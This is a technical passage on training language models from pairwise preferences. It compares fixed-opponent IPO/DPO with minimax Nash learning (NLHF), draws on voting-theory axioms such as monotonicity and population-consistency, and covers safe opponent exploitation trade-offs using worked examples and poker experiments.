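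Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss and the objective have the same solution if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, and μ and the reference policy can produce the same set of responses. If μ produces only the first two of three possible responses, the loss determines the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two but not the probability of the third.

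*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO's loss for controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping each probability close to the reference. This would not matter with unlimited data covering every response, because the ratios would then determine the whole policy, but it does matter with real datasets, which cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. For the same reason, Zhang and Ranganath do not count IPO's loss as direct win-rate optimization. The loss's minimum is the right solution, but a lower loss during training does not guarantee a higher win rate.

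Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tried IPO on four responses. Three form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth. This is an easy case because the fourth response is a Condorcet winner, and the result is not evidence about how to choose within a cycle.

### What a stationary target makes easier

With a fixed opponent, training becomes an ordinary supervised problem. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) contrast IPO, whose data and solution stay the same during training, with the game-solving method of Munos and colleagues, whose data and objective change with the policy. They show that if each pair comes from the current policy instead of a stored dataset, IPO's squared loss leads to the Nash equilibrium of the game with KL penalties.

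A moving opponent can also prevent training from converging. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of IPO in which the latest policy supplies some or all of the opponent's responses. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, and the reference policy is uniform and fixed. If the latest policy supplies all of the opponent's responses, then for any τ below about 0.115, a policy that starts near the equilibrium oscillates around it without converging. If half of the opponent's responses come from a fixed uniform distribution instead, the threshold falls to about 0.058. If the opponent is completely fixed, the policy converges for every τ.

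Chen and colleagues also simulated these updates on 118 cyclic matrices built from human ratings of four responses. On average, the oscillations grew as the reference policy or the opponent tracked the latest policy more closely, and as the penalty became weaker.

Convergence does not show that the resulting policy is good. A run against the opponent in the table above will reliably converge to a policy that mostly answers A, even though C beats A. Still, a developer can tell when the run has finished and can repeat it.

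A fixed opponent has other conveniences:

- Developers can reuse comparisons that they already have, without asking judges about new responses at every step.
- They train and store one policy, with no second player to update.
- They can check progress by collecting fresh comparisons with the same opponent.

Exploitability is harder to check because it requires searching for the strongest opponent, and a failed search may only mean that the search was poor.

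Reusing data also has a drawback. Calandriello and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a fixed dataset may choose bad responses outside it while its loss remains low. They suggest penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy or, where possible, collecting new data close to what the policy now produces. Collecting new data from the policy makes the method less simple, because the opponent then changes along with the policy unless the developer keeps the opponent separate from the source of new responses.

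The fixed target also makes IPO a convenient base for further theory. For example, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends the method to training under constraints and proves guarantees for finite datasets.

### Why direct optimization fell short in practice

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, directly maximizing win rate worked less well than their theory predicts. They used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two conversation datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. They first fine-tuned the model on each dataset's responses and used the result as both the starting model and the fixed opponent.

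For each dataset, they trained a judge model, relabelled all the comparisons with it and used it again to measure the final win rates, so the true preferences in the experiment were known exactly. They varied three things: the function h (probability, its logarithm or the log-odds), the KL penalty weight (1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001) and the source of preference estimates during training (the true judge, a second imperfect judge or a Bradley-Terry reward model). This gave 36 settings per dataset, all of which used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

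Neither a smaller penalty nor perfect knowledge of the preferences reliably improved the win rate, although in theory both should. With ordinary win rate and the true judge on OpenAssistant, the trained model won 66.7% of the time at a penalty weight of 0.01 but only 52.1% at 0.001. The highest win rate in any setting was 70.5%. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model's win rate was below 50%, so it did worse than the model it started from. Only two of those 19 used ordinary win rate, although Zhang and Ranganath found no systematic advantage for any choice of h.

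The best predictor of win rate was how well the optimization went. Final training loss correlated with win rate (p = 0.00008), but the source of the preference estimates (p = 0.97) and the penalty weight (p = 0.13) showed no clear relationship with it. Supervised fine-tuning, which has the weakest theoretical properties, performed about as well as its theory predicts. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the better a method's theoretical properties, the harder it is to optimize. They recommend running several random seeds when maximizing win rate directly, and choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by measured win rate.

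These results weaken the claim that a grounded objective is enough, but they do little to support optimizing against a moving opponent. If reinforcement learning has trouble optimizing against a fixed opponent, it would probably have at least as much trouble with a moving one. The experiments also covered only one small model and one algorithm, and they did not include IPO, which avoids reinforcement learning by using a squared loss.

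### Choosing the opponent

In Zhang and Ranganath's framework, developers can choose the opponent for a reason, which offers a reply to critics who still object that the choice is arbitrary. A developer deciding whether to replace a model should compare the candidate with that model, and a developer competing with a particular product should compare the candidate with that product. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of opponent does not affect which policy is best.

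Developers have less freedom to choose the opponent in practice than in theory, because IPO's opponent is whatever produced the stored responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the common version, in which the reference policy produced them, so each response's reward is its win rate against the model before training. A developer who wants a different opponent has to collect new comparisons or, as Zhang and Ranganath did, estimate them with a trained judge. The most convenient data may therefore not come from a well-chosen opponent.

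When preferences are cyclic, the reply works for a single decision with a single alternative, but not for a series of decisions, because every step around a cycle can be an improvement under the intended comparison.

It is also incomplete when two comparisons matter at once. Suppose the current model produces A, B and C with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a competitor's model produces them with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Under prevalence-consistency, a policy's score against both is a weighted average of its two win rates. The best response is A if the competitor's weight is below 75%, and B if it is above. The preference data don't determine the weights, so the developer needs some other reason for choosing them.

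## The case for a minimax policy

With a minimax policy, a developer does not have to decide how much weight to give each opponent, because the policy wins at least half the time against each one.

Germain Kreweras proposed a version of the minimax policy as a voting rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn gave it its present form, the maximal lottery, in 1984. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, reached the same solution, which they named the von Neumann winner, while studying systems such as search engines, which learn more reliably from users' comparisons than from their ratings. Munos and colleagues then made it the goal of training language models, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a simple way to train for it.

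### Why such a policy always exists

Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee against all opponents:

v = maximum over π of [minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

Here the first player commits to π and the opponent then picks the most damaging π′. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the result is the same if the opponent has to commit first:

v = minimum over π′ of [maximum over π of P(π ≻ π′)].

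The theorem depends on both players being free to randomize, which removes the advantage of moving second. If each player had to pick a single response in the running example, the player who commits first could guarantee at most 40%, by choosing A, which wins 40% of the time against C. The player who moves second could always get at least 60%.

The game is symmetric, so an opponent who commits first can guarantee the same win rate v as a first player who commits first. That leaves 1 − v for the first player. By the theorem, 1 − v = v, so v = 1/2.

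The strongest opponent of any policy can be a single response, so we can state the condition for a minimax policy without mentioning other policies. As Dudík and colleagues show, π is a minimax policy if and only if

Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ y′) ≥ 1/2 for every response y′, summed over all y.

These are linear inequalities, which standard software can solve for a list of responses.

### Solving the example

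Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C. Subtracting 50% from every entry of the matrix leaves the margins, and the policy needs a total margin of at least zero against each response:

- Against A: 0.1c − 0.3b ≥ 0, so c is at least 3b.
- Against B: 0.3a − 0.2c ≥ 0, so a is at least two-thirds of c.
- Against C: 0.2b − 0.1a ≥ 0, so b is at least half of a.

Together these give c ≥ 3b ≥ 1.5a ≥ c. The chain begins and ends with c, so every inequality is an equality. The only minimax policy is therefore the one given earlier, with shares of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, each proportional to the margin between the other two responses. Its total margin against each response is zero, so it scores exactly 50% against all three.

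C has the largest share even though its only win is the narrowest of the three. It is the only response that beats A, but it gains just 10 points while B loses 30, so the policy needs three times as much C as B to break even against A.

### What the guarantee costs

Against the opponent that gives A, B and C with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, always answering A wins 66% of the time, while the minimax policy wins 50%. The minimax policy protects against an opponent that always gives C, against which always answering A would win only 40%. A developer who is sure of the opponent doesn't need this protection. For one who isn't sure, it prevents a loss of at most 10 points but lowers the win rate against the expected opponent by 16.

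The trade-off is better against the other two opponents considered earlier. Where B is the best response, the minimax policy gives up 6 points and avoids an exploitability of 30. Where C is best, it gives up 5 points and avoids 20. Whether the minimax policy is worth using depends on these numbers and on how likely a rival is to use the winning response.

The minimax policy can win more than half the time against an opponent that sometimes gives weak responses. Suppose a fourth response, D, loses 90% of the time to each of the others. The minimax policy stays the same, because it already wins at least half the time against A, B and C, and it beats D 90% of the time. If the opponent gives D half the time and otherwise plays as before, the minimax policy wins 70% of the time. Always answering A would win 78%, so the gap between the two has narrowed from 16 points to 8.

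A minimax policy therefore wins at least 50% of the time, and more whenever the opponent makes mistakes like D. It does not exploit other weaknesses, such as overuse of B, because doing so would expose it to C.

### Why the policy has to randomize

Without a Condorcet winner, and barring exact ties, every response loses to some other response, so only a mixture of responses can guarantee a 50% win rate. If there is a Condorcet winner, always giving it is the only minimax policy. Dudík and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning from comparisons assumed a Condorcet winner, which they consider hard to defend when there are many policies to compare.

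Munos and colleagues argue that randomizing also suits a divided population. Their example has three responses and three groups of judges. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent on the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the minimax policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while a policy that maximizes a fitted reward always gives response 1. If the groups change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the minimax probabilities move by a few points, to 32%, 32% and 36%, but the reward-maximizing policy switches entirely to response 2.

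The minimax policy is not always this steady. In the running example, if C's win rate against A falls from 60% to 50.1%, the minimax probability of A rises gradually from 33% to 40%. If C's win rate then falls to 49.9%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%.

The same fact limits an argument that Swamy and colleagues make for randomizing. When two halves of a population prefer different options, they say, a tiny error in a reward model can lead the policy to give one option almost always, which leaves half the people dissatisfied. They say a minimax policy never makes a large part of the population consistently unhappy. But if 51% of judges prefer one of two responses, the minimax policy always gives that response and disappoints the other 49%. It randomizes when majorities form a cycle, which doesn't help a minority that loses every comparison.

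### What voting theory adds

Much of the theoretical case comes from research on voting rules, which examines what any reasonable way of combining preferences should do. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) use two requirements.

Population-consistency requires that if the preferences of two groups of judges select the same lottery over responses, the preferences of the combined group select it too. Maximal lotteries meet this requirement because win rates in the combined group are weighted averages of the win rates in the two groups, so a policy that wins at least half the time in both groups also does so when they are merged. Swamy and colleagues consider this property especially important for reusing preference datasets.

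Composition-consistency concerns near-copies of a response. Suppose C has three wordings, each of which does as well as the others against A and against B. Composition-consistency requires that A and B keep their probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, and that the three wordings share C's 1/2 in the proportions they would have if they were the only options. A uniform opponent fails this requirement badly, since adding two wordings of C changed the best response against it from A to B. Cloning-consistency is a weaker requirement that fixes only the probabilities of responses without copies.

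Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Choosing a random judge's favourite response, for example, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. They also prove that no rule that picks winners without assigning probabilities satisfies both population-consistency and cloning-consistency. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), which contains the original version of the uniqueness theorem, presents it as one way to settle an eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Several theorists regard population-consistency as the defining property of Borda's rule, and maximal lotteries combine it with Condorcet's principle that a response that beats all others should win. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the randomness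 prevents some of the strategic voting that deterministic rules allow.

The theorem assumes that every judge ranks all the responses, and no set of such judges could produce the matrix for A, B and C. One can still compute the minimax policy for that matrix, but the uniqueness result does not cover it.

The size of each majority also matters. Kreweras's original rule uses only the winner of each pair, so in any cycle of three it gives each response a third of the probability. In the running example, always answering A would beat that mixture 56.7% of the time. The 50% guarantee holds for Fishburn's version, which uses the margins.

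### What reward-based training misses

Swamy and colleagues prove that training on rewards can miss the minimax policy even with a uniform reference policy. In their example with three responses, a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. By the rule for cycles of three, the minimax shares of a, b and c are proportional to margins of 50, 50 and 20 points, so they are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6.

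Their proof makes the simplifying assumption that a reward model gives b the top score and gives a and c the same lower score. With a uniform reference policy, training then makes a and c equally likely at any penalty weight, whereas under the minimax policy response a is 2.5 times as likely as c. With equally common responses, Bradley-Terry scores would put c above a, because c wins 50% of the time on average and a only 40%. This strengthens the conclusion, because the trained policy would then favour c over a, the reverse of the minimax order.

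In the running example, B and C have equal average win rates, so a reward model fitted to an even mix of responses gives them equal scores. The minimax policy requires C to be three times as likely as B, and no penalty weight can produce that ratio from equal scores. DPO has the same problem, because it also relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

The theorem shows only that a single round of reward-based training can miss the minimax policy. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds might reach it on average if each round collects new comparisons from the current policy and updates the reward model often enough. The scores would then measure success against the current policy, so training would be close to playing the game.

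### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Its basic objective is the minimax policy for the game defined by a preference model. For actual training, they add a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. At the equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to an identical policy, so the solution for a fixed opponent applies with π in the opponent's place:

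π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

This is IPO's formula, except that the win rates are now against the policy itself.

In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training shifts the model slightly towards the winners, and the updated model plays against itself again. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough, because two players that start out identical would receive the same payoffs and make the same updates. They also prove that the average of all the policies from training approaches a minimax policy if the learning rule has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. However, the latest policy may keep circling, and storing an average of many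 language models takes a lot of memory. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, the current policy instead plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and they prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

That equilibrium differs from the minimax policy of the original game, and the table shows by how much in the running example. Exploitability here is measured in win rates, without penalties.

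| Reference shares of A, B and C | Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1 | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.4% | 6.4 points |
| equal | 0.1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% | 2.2 points |
| equal | 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 0.3 points |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 | 48.2% | 39.7% | 12.1% | 10.7 points |

The policy is nearly minimax when the reference shares are equal and the penalty is small. But if the reference policy strongly favours B, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is slightly more exploitable than always answering A. A developer who adopts NLHF for its 50% guarantee therefore has to check how far the penalty lowers the worst-case win rate below 50%.

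One option is to drop the penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a self-play method whose final policy converges to a minimax policy of the original game. The proof requires a minimax policy that gives every response some probability. The game with A, B and C meets this condition, but adding D breaks it, because no minimax policy gives D any probability. Real prompts have many responses like D, so the proof does not cover the full set of responses a language model could give.

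### When more support lowers a response's probability

A policy that follows judges' preferences should satisfy monotonicity, meaning that if some judges come to like a response more and nothing else changes, the policy should not give that response less often. Minimax policies can violate this. Suppose that A's win rate against B rises from 80% to 90%. The margins are now 20 points for B over C, 10 for C over A and 40 for A over B, so the minimax probabilities of A, B and C become 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. A's probability has fallen from 33% to 29% even though its support has grown. Because B now loses more heavily to A, breaking even against A requires four times as much C as B, and the increase in C lowers the probabilities of both A and B.

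*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) determines when a KL penalty prevents this. It proves that NLHF satisfies monotonicity for all possible preferences if and only if τ is at least 3/8. If every judge has a consistent ranking, with or without ties, the bound is 1/8. Munos and colleagues reported results with τ = 0.008, far below both bounds.

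Below the bound, only some sets of preferences produce a violation. In the running example, with equal reference shares, the same change in judges' opinions lowers A's probability from 35.2% to 30.6% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1 the probability falls by only about 0.3 points, and at τ = 1 it rises by a point.

Holliday and colleagues also measured how often violations occur in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of judgments, each with four responses and an average of about 17 judges. They took reference probabilities from three base models and counted only violations of at least one percentage point. At τ = 0.01, they found violations in 6 to 14 sets, depending on the model. Most sets are not close enough for one judge to matter, but among those where one judge could move a response's probability by at least a point, the rate was 3% to 7%. They found no violations at τ = 0.05 or above.

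Violations can be large given that only one judge changes a ranking. The median violation was mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points, and in one case with equal reference shares, a response's probability fell from 73% to 53% after a judge moved it up.

Training against a fixed opponent avoids the problem. If judges come to like a response more, its win rate against the opponent cannot fall and no other response's win rate can rise, so IPO cannot make that response less likely. Holliday and colleagues prove that DPO also satisfies monotonicity, for any penalty weight.

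However, DPO does worse than NLHF on a related test. Adding a judge who ranks a response first should not lower its probability, and adding one who ranks it last should not raise it. Holliday and colleagues found that, among the CoVal sets where one judge mattered, DPO at its usual setting failed this test in 14% to 20% of cases, and NLHF at τ = 0.01 failed in 4% to 10%.

Training order is a more frequent problem for NLHF. If a developer trains on one group's preferences and then on another's, reversing the order can change the result, which never happens with DPO's exact solution. In at least 18% of the CoVal sets at τ = 0.01, Holliday and colleagues found a way to split the judges so that the order changed the result, typically by 35 points of probability or more. Population-consistency does not help when developers train in stages, as they often do, because it concerns pooling the two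 groups' judgments.

Holliday and colleagues argue that the axioms that single out maximal lotteries are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity, though they do not conclude that developers should reject NLHF. Someone who accepts Brandl and Brandt's two requirements has to give up monotonicity, but the theorem alone gives no reason to choose those requirements over monotonicity, or the reverse.

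### Whose preferences the guarantee covers

The 50% guarantee applies to the preferences in the matrix, which in practice come from a trained preference model. Munos and colleagues point out that such a model has an advantage over a reward model because, with unlimited data, its estimate for two responses does not depend on which other responses are in the data. With limited data, its accuracy still depends on how many comparisons cover responses like those two.

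Suppose the model estimates that A beats C 51% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, and makes no other errors. A then looks like a Condorcet winner, so the minimax policy for the estimated game always answers A. But real judges prefer C to A 60% of the time.

If every estimate is within 11 points of the true value, so is every estimated win rate between two policies, because it is an average of those estimates. The true exploitability is therefore at most 11 points. But this limit depends on the worst estimate in the whole matrix, and an opponent can choose the response with the largest estimation errors. Training against a fixed opponent requires only estimates of how responses do against that opponent, and errors across its responses can partly cancel out.

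This gives the KL penalty a second role. Munos and colleagues introduce it partly because a preference model may be more accurate for the kinds of responses the reference policy produces. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a broad class of penalized games, errors in the matrix move the equilibrium by at most an amount proportional to the size of the errors divided by the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty therefore makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the preference model, but pulls it further from the minimax policy of the game that the model defines.

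## The case for trading some win rate for safety

A developer who knows the opponent only roughly has reason to want both a best response, which uses that knowledge, and a minimax policy, which protects against errors in it. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, illustrate the problem with a rock-paper-scissors tournament between 25 programs. One program played the minimax strategy, choosing at random, and finished 20th because it never took advantage of weak opponents. The five programs below it all tried to predict their opponents, and the worst of them lost heavily.

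Researchers studying poker and similar games have therefore looked for policies between these extremes. They let a policy be exploitable up to a limit and ask how much this can raise its win rate.

### Maximizing win rate under a limit

McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below what a minimax strategy guarantees. In terms of win rates, this means an exploitability of at most ε. The developer's problem is then to

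maximize P(π ≻ μ), subject to E(π) ≤ ε.

The limit relaxes each of the conditions for a minimax policy by ε. For every response y′,

Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ y′) ≥ 1/2 − ε, summed over all y.

The win rate against μ is linear too, so the software that finds minimax policies can also solve this problem.

Take the opponent that gives A, B and C with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, against which they win 66%, 48% and 40% of the time. The best policies are:

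| Limit on exploitability | A | B | C | Win rate against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 58.3% | 16.7% | 25% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.075 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 64.5% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Allowing the first five points of exploitability raises the win rate by 13 points, and allowing the next five raises it by only 3. Up to the 0.05 limit, the policy replaces C with A and leaves B alone. A wins 26 points more often than C against the expected opponent, and does only 10 points worse than C against an opponent that always gives A or always gives C. Past that limit, the policy has no C left to replace, so it can add more A only by giving up B, which is its defence against C. Each unit of probability moved from B to A raises the win rate against the expected opponent by 18 points and lowers it by 30 points against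 an opponent that always gives C.

The policy at the 0.05 limit has a worst-case win rate of 45%, compared with 40% for always answering A. However, it loses 55% of the time to an opponent that always gives A, whereas always answering A would tie.

For any preference matrix, each equal increase in allowed exploitability raises the best achievable win rate against μ by no more than the previous increase did. Mixing two policies gives the weighted average of their win rates against μ, and the mixture's exploitability is at most the weighted average of theirs. The trade-off curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

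How much the curve rises above that line depends on the opponent. Against the opponent with shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the best response is C. The first 3.3 points of exploitability raise the win rate by 3.7 points, and the remaining 16.7 raise it by only 1.3. Against the opponent with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the curve is a straight line, and each point of exploitability raises the win rate by 0.2 points all the way to always answering B.

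### Why blending the two extremes falls short

An easier way to compromise is to mix the minimax policy with the best response. In the example, the minimax policy has no exploitability and the best response, always answering A, has 10 points, so using each half the time gives 5 points. This mixture wins 58% of the time, the average of 50% and 66%, but the best policy with the same exploitability wins 63%.

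The blend gives A, B and C shares of 2/3, 1/12 and 1/4. Because it halves B's share, it loses 5 points to an opponent that always gives C, but it breaks even against one that always gives A. The better policy keeps B at 1/6 and loses 5 points to both, so it uses the allowance against A that the blend leaves unused. A blend would need an exploitability of about 8 points to win 63% of the time.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the same effect. If a player expects rock to do well and is willing to risk losing at most ε per game on average, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the best policy raises rock's probability by ε. Blending the minimax policy with rock raises it by only two-thirds as much.

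McCracken and Bowling tested each of the 24 predicting programs in their tournament with and without a safety algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, which finds the best policy within a limit and adjusts the limit after every game. With the algorithm, scores rose significantly for 15 programs and fell significantly for none. It cut RussRocker4's losing margin over 1,000 games against the tournament's winner from 519 points to 14, and RussRocker4 still beat the weakest programs by about as much as before.

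They then repeated the tournament with Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that blends the program's prediction with the minimax strategy. Hedge also helped many weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. Safe Policy Selection did significantly better than Hedge for 16 programs and significantly worse for one. The two algorithms also adjust their risk by different rules, so blending may not explain the whole difference.

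### Restricted Nash responses

In 2007, solving the constrained problem directly was impractical for large games. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed another way to find the same policies. Its example is a player who has studied an earlier version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The new version could play the other 25% in any way.

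One way to trade win rate for safety is to play a restricted Nash response to the opponent's known strategy μ. This is the learner's equilibrium policy in a game where the opponent must play μ with probability p and can otherwise choose any strategy σ. Setting p to 0 gives a minimax policy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response.

The free part of the opponent will use whatever beats the learner most often, so the learner maximizes

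p · P(π ≻ μ) + (1 − p) · [1/2 − E(π)].

The learner will give up at most (1 − p)/p points of win rate to reduce its exploitability by one point. This explains Johanson and colleagues' main theorem that every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response for some ε. If another policy were no more exploitable and won more often against μ, it would score higher under this trade-off, so the learner would not have chosen the restricted Nash response at equilibrium.

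In the running example with p = 1/2, the free half of the opponent gives A 20% of the time and C 80%. Combined with the known half, the opponent's overall shares of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A and B then each win 54% of the time and C wins 46%, so the learner drops C. It mixes A and B in a ratio of 5 to 1, which is the same policy the 0.05 limit gave, and the free half can't win more than the 55% it already wins.

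The same policy is best for every p between about 0.28 and 0.625, so a rough guess at p is enough here. Below that range the learner plays the minimax policy, and above it the learner always answers A. But p gives poor control over the choice of policy in a small game. No value of p singles out the best policy at a limit of 0.025, because at p = 5/18 that policy ties with every other policy on the first stretch of the curve.

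Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. They built approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically after observing 5 million hands of each. They then computed restricted Nash responses to the same programs, choosing p so that each response's exploitability was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The table gives results for four of the seven programs, but the averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium player, which itself averaged 56.

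| Known opponent | Best response: against it | Best response: average | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average | Near-equilibrium player: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best responses did badly against opponents they weren't built for. A60 is a very weak program, yet all six best responses built for other programs lost to it. The best response to A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against A60 but lost at least 305 against every other opponent. The restricted response to A60 gave up almost three-quarters of that gain, but it still won six times as much as the near-equilibrium player did, and it never lost more than 45 to any of the eight opponents.

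The averages give less support for compromise. Only four of the seven restricted responses averaged more than the near-equilibrium player, and three of those four did so by 3 millibets or less. A restricted response helps mainly against the opponent it was built for, or a similar one. For example, S1239 and S1399 are closely related programs, and the restricted response to S1399 beat S1239 by 105 millibets, only 6 less than the response built for S1239 did.

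Johanson and colleagues also tested the method against unseen opponents, using two independently developed programs. In matches of 1,000 hands, an adaptive player chose among four counter-strategies. It won more than the near-equilibrium player when the counter-strategies were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. This is better evidence for compromise than the results against known programs, though it covers only two opponents.

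The 100-millibet limit holds only in a simplified version of poker. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many for the computation, so Johanson and colleagues grouped similar hands until about 6 billion states remained. They warn that exploitability in the full game may differ. Likewise, if a developer computed a restricted response from a sample of a model's possible answers, its exploitability across all possible answers might differ.

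### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Both methods so far allow a policy to lose to a strong opponent, as long as it doesn't lose by much. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard for repeated games. Its algorithms guarantee at least the value of the game in expectation, which here means a 50% win rate over the whole series. A player may take a risk only after the opponent's mistakes have given it enough expected gain to cover the possible loss.

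Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that an opponent's mistakes, called gifts, are strategies that are not a best response to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The algorithms keep a running total of gifts. One of them plays an equilibrium strategy until the total covers the possible loss from playing a best response to the predicted opponent, then switches to that best response.

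In the game with only A, B and C, no opponent makes a gift, because every policy is a best response to the only minimax policy. Safe exploitation would therefore stay with the minimax policy and win 50% of the time against the known opponent, while a limit of 5 points would allow 63%.

The weak fourth response, D, makes gifts possible. Each time the opponent gives D, the minimax policy's expected win rate is 90%, 40 points above the guarantee. Always answering A can lose at most 10 points per comparison, so a single D offsets the largest possible loss from four such comparisons. The player can't exploit an opponent in this way if it overuses B but never gives D.

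Safe Policy Selection lies between this standard and a fixed limit. After each game, it updates its limit by the rule

new ε = old ε + f(t) + (expected payoff against the opponent's move − minimax value),

where f(t) is a small allowance that shrinks over time. The player can thus take some risks before the opponent has made any mistake. McCracken and Bowling prove that total expected losses never exceed the sum of these allowances, which in their tournament was about 7.5 points over 1,000 games. The average loss per game goes to zero, but only in the long run. Jeary and Turrini consider this the method's main theoretical weakness for matches of limited length. More recently, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combined minimax play with an algorithm that learns from past results, and proved that the combination can exploit weak strategies in repeated games with essentially no expected risk.

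These guarantees hold only if the player sees the opponent's moves and can change strategy between rounds. A developer who trains a model once and releases it has no running total to draw on. A fixed limit or a restricted Nash response is better suited to a single round of training.

### The KL penalty as an accidental compromise

Most developers already use what looks like a compromise, because a KL penalty keeps training from reaching the best response. With a fixed opponent, IPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(win rate/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the opponent with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is also the reference policy, as when both are the model before training. The last column of the table gives the highest win rate any policy can achieve with the same exploitability or less.

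| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Win rate | Exploitability | Strongest reply | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 0.160 | A | 66% |
| 0.1 | 63.7% | 31.6% | 4.7% | 59.1% | 0.090 | A | 65.4% |
| 0.07 | 79.8% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 62.2% | 0.053 | A | 63.2% |
| 0.067 | 81.6% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 62.6% | 0.048 | A or C | 62.6% |
| 0.06 | 86.0% | 12.8% | 1.1% | 63.4% | 0.060 | C | 63.6% |
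| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 0.100 | C | 66% |

As the penalty weakens, the win rate rises steadily, but exploitability first falls and then rises. The reference policy gives B too often, so it loses to A. Training replaces B with A, which reduces the loss to A and increases the loss to C. Exploitability is the larger of these two losses, so it is lowest when they are equal, which happens when B's share is 1/6.

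At τ = 0.067 the KL penalty does as well as the constrained solution, but only because this reference happens to start with plenty of B. Every best policy with a limit of up to 5 points gives B exactly 1/6 of the time. IPO sets B's share from its reference probability and its win rate against the fixed opponent, without accounting for B's value as a defence against C. A restricted Nash response penalizes exploitability itself, whereas a KL penalty discourages any move away from the reference, even one that makes the policy safer.

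The same weight can have the opposite effect with another opponent. If the opponent and reference policy both have shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the reference has an exploitability of 6 points. Training raises this to 9 points at τ = 0.067 and to about 27 at τ = 0.02. The developer gains little, because even the best response wins only 56% of the time.

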